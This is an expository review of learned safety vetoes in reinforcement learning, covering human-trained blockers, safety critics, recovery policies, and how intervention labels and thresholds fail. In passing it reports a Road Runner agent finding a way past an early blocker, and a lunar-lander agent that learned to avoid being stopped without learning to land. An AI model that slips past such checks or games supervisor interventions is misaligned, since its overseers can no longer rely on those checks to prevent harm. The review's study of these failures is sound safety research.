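# Learned safety critics and human-trained blockers that override a task policy

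## What a learned veto is and the terms needed to discuss it

A learned veto is a trained component of an AI agent that can block or replace a proposed action before the agent carries it out. The task policy is the part of the agent that proposes actions to do a job, such as moving a robot or playing a video game. Designers add a veto because many agents learn by trial and error, and some errors break equipment or injure people.

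In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any block. Suppose the gripper is beside the red block, and another block stands close against it. The task policy proposes moving forward and closing the fingers. Before the command reaches the motors, a second neural network uses the same scene and the proposed movement to estimate the chance that a block will fall, on this step or a later one. If the estimate exceeds a threshold set by the designers, the arm instead makes a movement chosen by a separate policy, which is trained only to lower the estimate. Otherwise, the arm makes the proposed movement. The process then repeats with the slightly changed scene.

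The task policy, the veto and any replacement actions therefore form a composite policy, which is what acts on the blocks. In this task, the composite policy came to nudge the red block clear of its neighbours before gripping it.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by acting and receiving a numerical score. The state is the situation the agent is in, here the position of the arm and of every block. An action is the command for one time step. A policy is a rule that takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The reward is the score the agent receives after a step. An episode is one attempt at the task. In *Recovery RL*, a toppled block ends the episode, as it would in a real laboratory, where somebody has to set the blocks up again.

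The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and usually a little below 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a Markov decision process as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$ of states, actions, probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$.

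The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A veto that looks only at the current state and the proposed action relies on this assumption. Real sensor readings often leave out part of the state. For example, a single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving. For this reason, in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their veto for humanoid robots performing flips the twenty most recent sets of sensor readings.

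A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, with a limit on each. In the block task, the cost is 1 in a state where a block has toppled and 0 everywhere else. A limit on expected cost still allows an occasional accident if the average stays low enough. Kushwaha and colleagues note that rules that must hold at every step are harder to learn, and engineers often leave them to an external mechanism that checks each action. A learned veto is one such mechanism.

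### Three questions about a proposed action

A blocker is a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into categories, and it labels a proposed action in a given state as catastrophic or acceptable. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained blockers to imitate a person who had watched an agent play Atari games and stopped its catastrophic actions. They counted an action as catastrophic if the overseer found it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian.

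A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the probability, usually discounted, that an action will lead to a failure later. It can be trained with very little safety information. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), the agent's only safety information is one bit at each step that indicates whether it has failed. In the paper's robot-arm task, for example, failure means a toppled block. The critic has to learn from these bits which earlier actions made failure likely.

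When the veto fires in *Recovery RL*, a second policy trained to reduce danger, called the recovery policy, acts in place of the task policy. Simpler systems use a fixed substitute action.

The block task shows the difference between the first two questions. Suppose the arm grips the red block at an angle that wedges the block against its neighbour. Nothing has fallen, so a person watching for falls might see nothing to stop, yet any lift from there may bring the neighbour down. A blocker trained on that person's decisions will allow the grip, while a good safety critic will give it a high risk estimate. That estimate also depends on which policy acts next, since a wedged block is less dangerous if a careful recovery policy takes over than if the task policy carries on. Ju and colleagues start their design from this point and estimate safety separately for each policy that might take control.

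Control engineers call the whole arrangement a safety filter and divide it into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention mechanism, as in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). Blockers and safety critics are both monitors, a recovery policy is a fallback, and the threshold rule is the intervention mechanism. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), such a filter keeps a system safe indefinitely if the system starts in the set of states where the fallback can hold it safe and the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor. When the monitor and fallback are learned, nobody knows the exact boundary of that set.

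### Why learn the veto at all

The obvious alternative to a learned veto is a set of hand-written rules, which works for a speed limit or a maximum motor torque but works badly when accidents come in many forms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the examples of an agent running a power grid and one on a search-and-rescue mission, where coding against every possible failure is unlikely to be feasible. A simple requirement such as "do not topple a block" is also hard to write as a rule when the input is a camera image.

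A formally verified shield offers much more, because it enforces a specification whatever the learning agent does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an engineer supplies the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The engineer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, meaning a simplified model of how it responds to actions. An algorithm then constructs the shield from both. The shielded agents in the paper's experiments performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The drawback is the need for an abstraction, which the paper argues is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. For a crowded table of blocks, the abstraction would have to cover friction, contact and weight. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) add in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement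 Learning* that classical safety filters scale poorly as the number of variables grows. A verified shield is the better tool where a trustworthy model and a precise statement of danger exist, and learned vetoes are for cases where either is missing.

A third option is to leave the agent unblocked and punish it, with a large negative reward whenever a block falls. How large? Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked this out for a world without chance events, in which an agent that has passed the point of no return reaches the accident within $H$ steps. After the accident the agent receives $-C$ at every step for ever. Every safe action then has a higher value than every unsafe one, provided that

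$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if the accident follows within 10 steps, and about 1.73 if it can take 100. Discounting shrinks a distant penalty, so a mistake whose consequences arrive late needs a bigger one. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved a related result: some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe as well as optimal for the original task, and any larger penalty does too.

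These results concern the policy an agent would have after learning perfectly, so they do not guarantee safety during training. A model-free agent, which learns from experience without building a model that predicts consequences, has to knock over some blocks before it can learn from the penalty. It may also forget what it learned. Saunders and colleagues gave agents heavy penalties without blocking their actions, and the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the catastrophe was and had to cause it again to relearn.

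A learned veto also needs examples of danger. A human overseer can label an action as catastrophic and stop it in the same moment, so no harm occurs, but this takes hours of attention. Designers can also let accidents happen at a time and place they choose. For the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues guided the arm towards the red block and added random noise to its movements near the block, to make toppling likely. Ju and colleagues generated all their training falls in simulation.

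### Missed catastrophes and needless blocks

A veto can err in two ways. A missed catastrophe, or false negative, is a dangerous action that the veto lets through. A needless block, or false positive, is an acceptable action that it stops. Most vetoes output a number and compare it with a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A veto that blocks every action misses no catastrophes, but it also prevents the policy from completing its task.

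The right threshold depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms. Saunders and colleagues cared most about misses, so they advise starting with a threshold so strict that it causes many needless blocks, then relaxing it gradually until the agent can learn the game. Ju and colleagues instead limited false alarms to at most 1% of the episodes in which the robot would have stayed stable. In simulation with random disturbances, their complete system cut the share of flips in which the robot's head hit the ground from 27.7% to 1.6%. The share of successful flips fell from 62.1% to 59.6%, which is a worthwhile trade for an expensive robot.

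A low error rate can be misleading because a veto makes so many decisions. If a veto misses one in a thousand dangerous actions, and the task policy proposes one every minute, a dangerous action will get through about every 17 hours on average, assuming the misses are random. But there is little reason to expect random misses, because a network tends to go wrong in particular kinds of situation. An agent that keeps returning to one of those situations will get dangerous actions past the veto far more often than the average suggests.

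### Catastrophes that a last-moment change can avert

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if the agent can still avert it by changing its action just before it would happen. In their version of Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent must keep its paddle out of a zone at the bottom of the screen, which it can always do by moving up at the last moment. Losing a point is not locally avoidable, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle. Saunders and colleagues tested their blockers only on locally avoidable catastrophes.

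Thomas and colleagues describe two cars approaching a pedestrian. One is far enough away to stop if it brakes in time. The other is so close and moving so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They call the second car's state irrecoverable. Other researchers call such states unviable, and call the set of states from which failure is still avoidable the viability kernel. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) treats safety as a matter of degree by measuring how many of the available actions would keep the system inside the kernel. A car that must brake hard immediately is still inside the kernel, but few of its available actions would keep it there.

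*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested how braking distance affects a blocker. A simulated puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version, the puck could change its speed by 0.025 in a single step, so it could stop immediately. In the other, it could change its speed by only 0.002 per step and needed about a dozen steps to stop from full speed. The forbidden area and the rule for labelling danger were the same in both versions, so only the braking distance differed. A blocker that checked one step ahead protected the puck in the first version but failed in the second, where the veto had to act up to ten steps earlier.

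Jumping is a clearer example because a body in the air has little to push against. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) analyses a simple model of a hopping robot, a weight on a springy leg. If the top of a hop is below a certain height, every action available to the model makes the next hop lower, until it falls. The fall is therefore already unavoidable at the top of that first low hop, while the model is in mid-air and undamaged.

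Whether it is too late to intervene also depends on which outcome the intervention is meant to prevent. Under the strongest disturbances that Ju and colleagues simulated, the robot could often be protected even when it could not complete its flip. The task policy completed only 15% of its flips. A policy that took over partway through, gave up the flip and tried to land on its feet succeeded in 62% of trials, and one that only tried to fall without hitting the head succeeded in 96%.

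### Rare and new situations

A competent task policy rarely needs a veto except in unusual situations, which are almost by definition scarce in the veto's training data. They become scarcer as the agent's behaviour improves. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. As the agent learns, it also reaches states that nobody saw when the veto was trained. This is distribution shift, a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that occur when the veto is in use.

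*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a learned filter to supervise a real robot arm as it pulls a block from a Jenga tower. The training towers all had the same arrangement, apart from small variations in position. The filter was unreliable on towers with an entirely different arrangement, although it could still detect that they were unfamiliar. Ju and colleagues also found that the veto depended on training coverage in their flips. Matching the training states to the states in which the veto would have to decide affected its switching decisions more than the network's architecture, memory length and sensors combined.

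*Learning to be Safe* (2020) proves that an agent whose safety critic screens out risky actions keeps its discounted probability of failure below a chosen limit, but the proof assumes that the critic estimates this probability correctly for every state and action the agent experiences. That assumption is most plausible in familiar states. The central question about learned vetoes is how they behave in unfamiliar states, where the task policy is most likely to make a mistake and the veto has the least data to recognise it.

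## Blockers trained on human interventions

Most later work on blockers starts from human intervention reinforcement learning, a scheme that Saunders and colleagues published in 2017. Hilleli and El-Yaniv had already used human feedback to train a classifier of unsafe states that hands control to a safe policy, according to *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018). Saunders and colleagues set the stricter goal of having an agent learn its whole task without a single catastrophe, even at the start, when it knows nothing.

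### The scheme step by step

A person sits between the agent and the game and, at every time step, sees the current state $s$ and the action $a$ that the task policy proposes. The person lets acceptable actions through but replaces a catastrophic one with a safe action $a^*$, and the agent then receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of its normal reward. The system stores every pair $(s, a)$ with a label, blocked or allowed. Two of the researchers did this job for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down to give them time to react.

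They then paused the game and trained the blocker on the stored pairs. The blocker is a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. It takes the game screen and the proposed action and returns a number between 0 and 1. The network for Pong had only two convolutional layers of four filters each. The blocker stops any action that scores above a threshold, which the researchers set low to avoid missing actions it should block. Under the scheme, the person keeps watching until the blocker performs well on labelled examples held back from training.

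The blocker then permanently replaces the person, and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The task policy continues to learn during this time, but the blocker does not.

### Results in Pong and Space Invaders

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens from behind defensive barriers, the catastrophe was shooting a barrier. Both are locally avoidable. To prevent them, the Pong blocker replaced the agent's action with "up", and the Space Invaders blocker removed "fire" from the agent's action.

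The blocked agents caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each. The blocked agents also improved faster than agents that received only penalties, even though frequent blocking changes how a game responds to the agent and could have made learning harder. The third game, Road Runner, was harder because deaths took more varied forms, and the agent eventually found a way past an early blocker. The final blocker made deaths 50 times rarer but did not eliminate them.

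Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the Pong blocker would work with agents other than the one it was trained on. They attached it to agents with other network designs, to one that used a different learning algorithm, and to one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophic action, and all of the agents mastered the game. This is good evidence that a blocker can be reused with new agents, at least for a catastrophe this simple. The forbidden zone looks much the same whichever agent approaches it, so the blocker had few unfamiliar images to classify.

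### Why penalties alone did not work

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that a person blocked only at first. After that, the agents could cause catastrophes but received a penalty for each one. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the maximum reward for an episode, so no reward in the episode could make up for a catastrophe. (The Space Invaders comparison is weaker because the learning algorithm there limited all rewards and penalties to 1 point.) These agents came to cause catastrophes only rarely, but they never stopped entirely.

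The two plausible causes were forgetting and chance. The policy sampled actions from its network's probabilities, so it might occasionally have drawn a bad one. To separate the two causes, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a blocked Pong agent still attempted catastrophic actions, which is how many it would have caused with the blocker switched off. They varied how the agent chose its actions and whether it was still learning, using a learning rate of 0 to freeze the network.

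| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning raised the rate to about one attempt in 13 episodes. Freezing the network cut the rate to a quarter, and doing both brought it to zero. Learning was therefore the main cause. Once an agent avoids the zone, its new experience contains almost no penalties, and further training overwrites what it learned from the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In an agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

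The blocker does not forget, because its training has ended. It is less clear whether it can ever be switched off. In a 2020 interview, *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders expected the agent to eventually learn not to propose blocked actions, and then to be safe to deploy. The Pong results support this only for a policy that has stopped learning, always takes its most probable action, and faces situations like those in the test.

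### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimated the time a person must spend with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

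$\rho$ was low because the agent was incompetent. A new agent constantly moved towards the forbidden zone, but after about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or most of a year at eight hours a day. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues regard as the limit of human speed, it would have taken two weeks around the clock.

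Training a blocker takes longer when the agent is safer, because a safer agent provides fewer examples of the actions to block. Agents that learn quickly make this worse because they stop providing examples sooner. Blocking also reduces the number of examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. It therefore never went under the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to collect examples there. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

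Xu and colleagues (2021) used similar tricks, hiding penalties from the agent during labelling so that it would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and starting some episodes close to an obstacle. Labelling took three to five hours per task, at about 0.1 seconds per label. This works well in a simulator, but with a real car or robot, someone would have to arrange each near-accident and be certain of preventing a collision.

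A few hours of labelling can still replace many more hours of watching when catastrophes occur early and often. In Space Invaders, a person labelled about 40,000 frames in 4 hours, while the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level. In a conference version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all 5 million would take 125 hours. That seems to be a slip, since 125 is the number of four-hour sessions needed, which total 500 hours. But all the catastrophes they studied could happen at the start of a game. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, which would take a person at least a year to watch.

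### What an intervention label records and omits

An intervention label records whether a particular person stepped in at a particular moment. In a slowed-down Atari game, this is close to a judgment of the action itself. Even so, Saunders and colleagues checked the Space Invaders and Road Runner labels by hand, partly by looking for frames where the blocker disagreed with the person. In Road Runner, correcting labels and retraining the blocker for 20 minutes cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

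When a robot runs at full speed, human interventions are less reliable as labels of which actions are unsafe, because people react late. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) had an operator watch a robot arm and take control when it was about to fail. The operator needed about two seconds to react, during which the robot carried out roughly 15 actions. A blocker trained directly on this record would learn that those actions were acceptable, so Liu and colleagues put the 15 actions before each takeover in a separate class and gave them no weight in training. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) addresses the delay itself by showing the person a forecast of the agent's path so that they can step in before anything goes wrong.

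People also intervene for reasons other than danger. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm over 24 training runs, and used a reference policy trained for each task to estimate how good every state and action was. Relative to the best available action, the robot's proposed actions were about as good when people intervened as when they did not, but progress had stalled or reversed in the steps before an intervention. A blocker given only the current state and the proposed action cannot recognise this pattern. One that could would often be detecting a robot that was stuck rather than one about to break something. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the purpose of each takeover, since pulling a robot back from danger and helping it finish a job teach different things.

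Supervisors also differ in how much risk they accept. Liu and colleagues used one operator for each task and warn that the operator's skill and risk tolerance may have biased the results. Labels from one operator are not enough to determine how much of the boundary between blocked and allowed actions reflects real danger rather than that operator's caution.

The absence of an intervention is the hardest label to interpret. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse this using $\phi(s, a)$, the probability that the supervisor steps in when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. An action can have $\phi = 0$ and still lead to a state where an intervention is unavoidable. The label "allowed" therefore means only that the supervisor saw no need to stop the agent yet. This matters most when a catastrophe is not locally avoidable.

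An agent can also learn to avoid interventions without learning to do the task. Pronovost and colleagues simulated a supervisor who stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground. Their method also penalises the agent for departing from an earlier, partly competent policy, and that agent learned to land. The method worked with delayed and erratic interventions too, although all the supervisors in these experiments were simulated.

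### Blockers combined with a model of the environment

Giving the agent a learned model of its environment is one way to get more from a few hours of labelling. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, did this in two small grid worlds where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into fire or water. The agent first explored at random for 50 episodes to train the model, and a planner then used the model to choose actions for another 150. The planner's successful attempts were the starting point for a model-free agent. A person blocked dangerous actions for at most the first 1,000 steps, then a blocker took over.

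| Catastrophes during training | Fire grid | Water grid |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent, no blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent, no blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid agent with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The model reduced catastrophes at least as much as the blocker did, and the two worked best together. Prakash and colleagues also report that blockers trained on the planner's data were better at imitating the person. In their figures, the improvement was almost entirely a reduction in needless blocks. With 2,000 labelled steps, 22% of interventions were needless for a blocker trained on a model-free agent's data, and none were for a blocker trained on the planner's data. Both kinds of blocker caught about 98% of dangerous actions, averaged over the four amounts of data tested.

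The water grid also shows that a good test score does not guarantee safety. After 1,000 labelled steps, the blocker trained on the planner's data caught every dangerous action in a held-out test set. The hybrid agent whose blocker was trained on the same number of steps still ended up in the water 22 times. The most likely explanation is that the agent tried things during its long training that the test set did not contain.

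Xu and colleagues used a model to simulate what would happen next, so the person had only to recognise an obstacle, not judge whether a collision was coming. Before each action, the system simulated several steps ahead under the current task policy, scored each step with four separately trained blockers, and intervened if any step's average score passed a threshold. They tested this on a simulated sliding puck, two-jointed arm and four-legged walking robot. Their version of the 2017 scheme, with the same blockers but no lookahead, failed with the slow-stopping puck and could not reliably protect the arm or the walking robot. It also lacked the new system's bonus for safe exploration and its penalty that grew near danger, so lookahead may not account for the whole difference. The simulated steps must cover the distance the agent needs to avoid the obstacle, so the designers must know roughly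 what that distance is.

### Human takeovers in robot learning

In robotics, the person usually doesn't just block actions but takes the controls, steers the robot out of trouble and hands it back. This records when help was needed and gives an example of what to do. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained a car this way to weave between parked vehicles. The policy learned to copy the driver's actions during takeovers, and the method also used the timing of the takeovers.

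Kelly and colleagues built the policy from several networks and used the disagreement between the networks' outputs as a measure of doubt, which tends to be high in situations that are rare in the training data. They recorded this measure each time the driver took over, and set the threshold for too much doubt at the average of the last quarter of these values, when the policy was closest to its final form. In simulation, the finished policy had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started from states below the threshold as it did from otherwise similar states above it.

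Learning a single threshold takes far fewer takeovers than training a blocker from scratch, but the threshold depends on when the driver takes over. A driver who reacts late will probably do so at a higher level of doubt, which raises the threshold, and Kelly and colleagues found that even a modest increase made dangerous parts of the road count as safe. They used the threshold only to evaluate the finished policy and left automatic switching to future work. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) implemented automatic switching by calling for a person when a situation is new or risky.

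Liu and colleagues built a system called Sirius that used human takeovers to decide which data the task policy should copy. They gave the operator's corrections half the weight in training, although these made up a small share of the data. Over three rounds of deployment and retraining, the robot needed less and less help. It still could not block its own actions, so a person had to watch it constantly. A successor, *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), addresses this by using the intervention labels from each round to retrain both the task policy and a set of predictors that flag trouble in the next round.

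Larger fleets make it more important to clean the data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the method of Kelly and colleagues to 96 robots and filters out the moments around each handover, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly. This is sensible for training a policy to copy a person's actions, but for training a blocker it would remove the moments that show when the person judged it necessary to intervene.

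### Predicting the next takeover

The recent work most similar to the 2017 blocker is a network that predicts when a person is about to take over. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained it for a robot hand with 16 joints. The operator pressed a pedal to take control, and the network learned to predict from the current state and action whether the pedal would be down at the next step. The network is part of a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of an action.

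Yin and colleagues used the prediction during training to steer the task policy away from actions likely to bring on a takeover, not to block those actions. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the robot's steps towards the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar system without the world model. When the researchers kept the world model but switched off the steering, the operator had to intervene for longer, so the takeover predictions helped. In final tests without operator corrections, the hand picked up a Lego brick in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 for the simpler system.

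The labels in this experiment were unusually clean because the operator followed a fixed rule, taking over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object. The experiment used one operator, and one training run for each method and task. Yin and colleagues warn that the predictor inherits this operator's threshold and habits and may need recalibrating for someone more or less cautious. They also kept the predictor's output out of the reward because one person's habits would have distorted the agent's estimates of how well it was doing.

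Other systems predict failure to call for human help. *AutoIntervene* (2026) scores the camera images and the robot's planned movements, passes control to an operator when the scores fall outside calibrated limits, and uses the operator's corrections as new training data. *ARMADA* (2025) also detects failures automatically. Over two rounds of retraining, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA started from a higher rate because its procedure for rewinding the robot after a failure initially required more human help.

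Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train the intervention agent in *UniIntervene++* without takeover labels. The agent chooses between letting the task policy continue, guiding the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and running a pre-programmed routine. It learns which choice is best from whether the task succeeds, with a small penalty for each use of assistance. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% for a system in which the operator made all these decisions, and the success rate was slightly higher. A person still stood by to override the robot for safety, so the experiment does not show that the agent could replace a human in that role.

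Lin and colleagues abandoned fixed intervention rules because the help a robot needs changes as it improves. The Pong blocker could stay fixed because entering the forbidden zone is a catastrophe whichever agent tries it. But when a human takes over because the robot isn't making progress, the takeover reflects the abilities of that version of the policy. A blocker trained on such takeovers may keep interrupting later versions that could have succeeded alone.

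## Safety critics that estimate the chance of future failure

A walking robot that falls after scuffing a foot usually does so several steps later, when no motor command can save it. A classifier that checks only whether the next step brings a fall will allow the scuff and block the final action, when blocking it makes no difference. Designers use a safety critic, which estimates the chance of future failure, to catch the scuff itself.

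### Passing the warning back from a failure

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues define the critic's score with a recursion:

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$$

Here $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the agent takes there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. An action's score is therefore the average score of the next action, reduced slightly by the discount factor $\gamma$.

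In a failure state, $1-c$ is zero, so the score is exactly 1 and later steps add nothing. Without that factor, the critic would count the same fall again at every step the robot spent on the floor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total would approach 10, but a probability can't exceed 1.

To train the critic, the system stores each state and action with what came next. It then adjusts the network to move each score towards the value on the right of the equation, using a slightly older copy of the network to score the next state and action. Suppose a robot falls at step 20. The score for step 19 moves towards 0.9, then the score for step 18 moves towards 0.81, and repeated training raises the scores of earlier steps back to the scuff. Nobody has to label the scuff, which is the main advantage over a blocker trained on human interventions. But each score depends on another score, so an error in one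 state spreads to the states before it.

### How early the veto fires

If failure is certain and $n$ steps away, the correct score is $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action four steps before the failure scores 0.656 and an action five steps before it scores 0.590. A veto with a threshold of 0.65 therefore allows the earlier action and blocks the later one. If the agent's last chance to recover was six steps before the failure, where the score was 0.531, the veto comes two steps too late. The critic's scores were all correct, but the threshold was too high for this failure.

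Designers can make the veto fire earlier by lowering the threshold or raising $\gamma$. In this example, either a threshold of 0.53 or a $\gamma$ of 0.94 would be enough. The table shows how many steps before failure the veto first fires when failure is certain.

| Threshold | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1 | 4 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 11 | 119 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 21 | 229 |

Both changes have a drawback, because the score combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure five steps away scores the same as a 66% chance of failure on the next step. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 gives 21 steps of warning of a certain failure, but the veto then also stops any action with a 12% chance of immediate failure, which may be too cautious for the task.

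Raising $\gamma$ makes small background risks add up. If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at every step, whatever it does, the critic's score is about 0.01 with $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.09 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.5 with $\gamma = 0.999$. In the last case, a threshold of 0.3 would block every action. Removing the discount makes the problem worse. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out that the probability of staying safe for ever is typically zero from every state of a noisy system, so this probability cannot help to choose between actions.

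*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) explains the discount as an imagined probability of $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends after each step, for reasons unrelated to the task. The discounted score is then the probability of failing before the episode ends. A larger $\gamma$ makes the critic count failures further in the future, since the imagined episode lasts 10 steps on average with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

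All this assumes that the network's output is accurate, but Jang and colleagues warn that many critics' scores do not correspond to real probabilities. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that predictors of future safety for simulated and small physical vehicles were typically overconfident before recalibration against observed outcomes. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot tilted a bottle of rice, and the researchers used 50 recorded spills to find the threshold at which each of two failure predictors would miss about 12% of spills. The thresholds were 0.02 for one predictor and 0.24 for the other. A threshold copied from one critic to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, and one calibrated on one kind of spill may not suit another.

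### Whose future behaviour the score assumes

The action $a'$ in the recursion has to come from some policy, and the correct score depends on which one. In the earlier example, a robot arm's grip has wedged a block against its neighbour. The task policy on its own always topples the neighbour four steps later, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the correct score for the grip is $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. The composite policy topples it only half the time, because the veto blocks the lift in the other half, so the score is 0.328. A perfect rescuer would let go and topple nothing, so the score is 0.

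A safety critic needs to estimate the chance of failure under the composite policy, meaning the task policy together with its overrides, because that policy controls the agent after an action is allowed. The critic will block actions needlessly if it assumes the task policy runs unprotected, and it will allow grips that the agent cannot undo if it assumes a perfect rescuer.

Training a critic for the composite policy is awkward because the composite policy depends on the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a related problem with old data. If the agent behaved recklessly early in training, accidents followed even its careful actions, and a critic trained on those episodes will rate careful actions as dangerous. They therefore collect the critic's data with the veto switched on and keep a small store of recent episodes for it. In their implementation, however, the action $a'$ used to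 compute the training target comes from the task policy without the veto, so the critic's score does not exactly describe either the task policy or the composite policy. They left the veto out of the targets because the untrained critic rated almost everything as dangerous, and using it to mask the targets would have ruled out most safe actions.

In *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), $a'$ comes from a separate network, the backup actor, which searches for the least harmful action in each state. The critic scores the worst harm on the path ahead rather than the probability of failure. Such a backup actor tends to propose untried actions, for which the critic's scores are guesses, so the researchers let it control the robot for part of some training episodes. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, the system kept the walking robot out of a protected zone with a safety rate of 99.95%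 and retained 97% of the reward the robot earned without a filter. Zhang and colleagues call the critic's score a practical estimate, not a certificate, because of the discount and the network's errors.

Designers can also tie the score to one backup policy. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) labels an action as a hazard if a given backup policy fails to recover after it. These labels match what happens after a veto as long as the backup policy stays the same. If it is replaced, the critic will block some actions unnecessarily when the new policy is better and permit some dangerous actions when it is worse.

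### Practising failure before the real task

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, or SQRL. The agent first practises an easier task where failure is tolerable, such as in a simulator, and the critic learns from its failures. During this pretraining, the agent favours actions whose estimated chance of failure is just below the threshold, because the critic learns most from them about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

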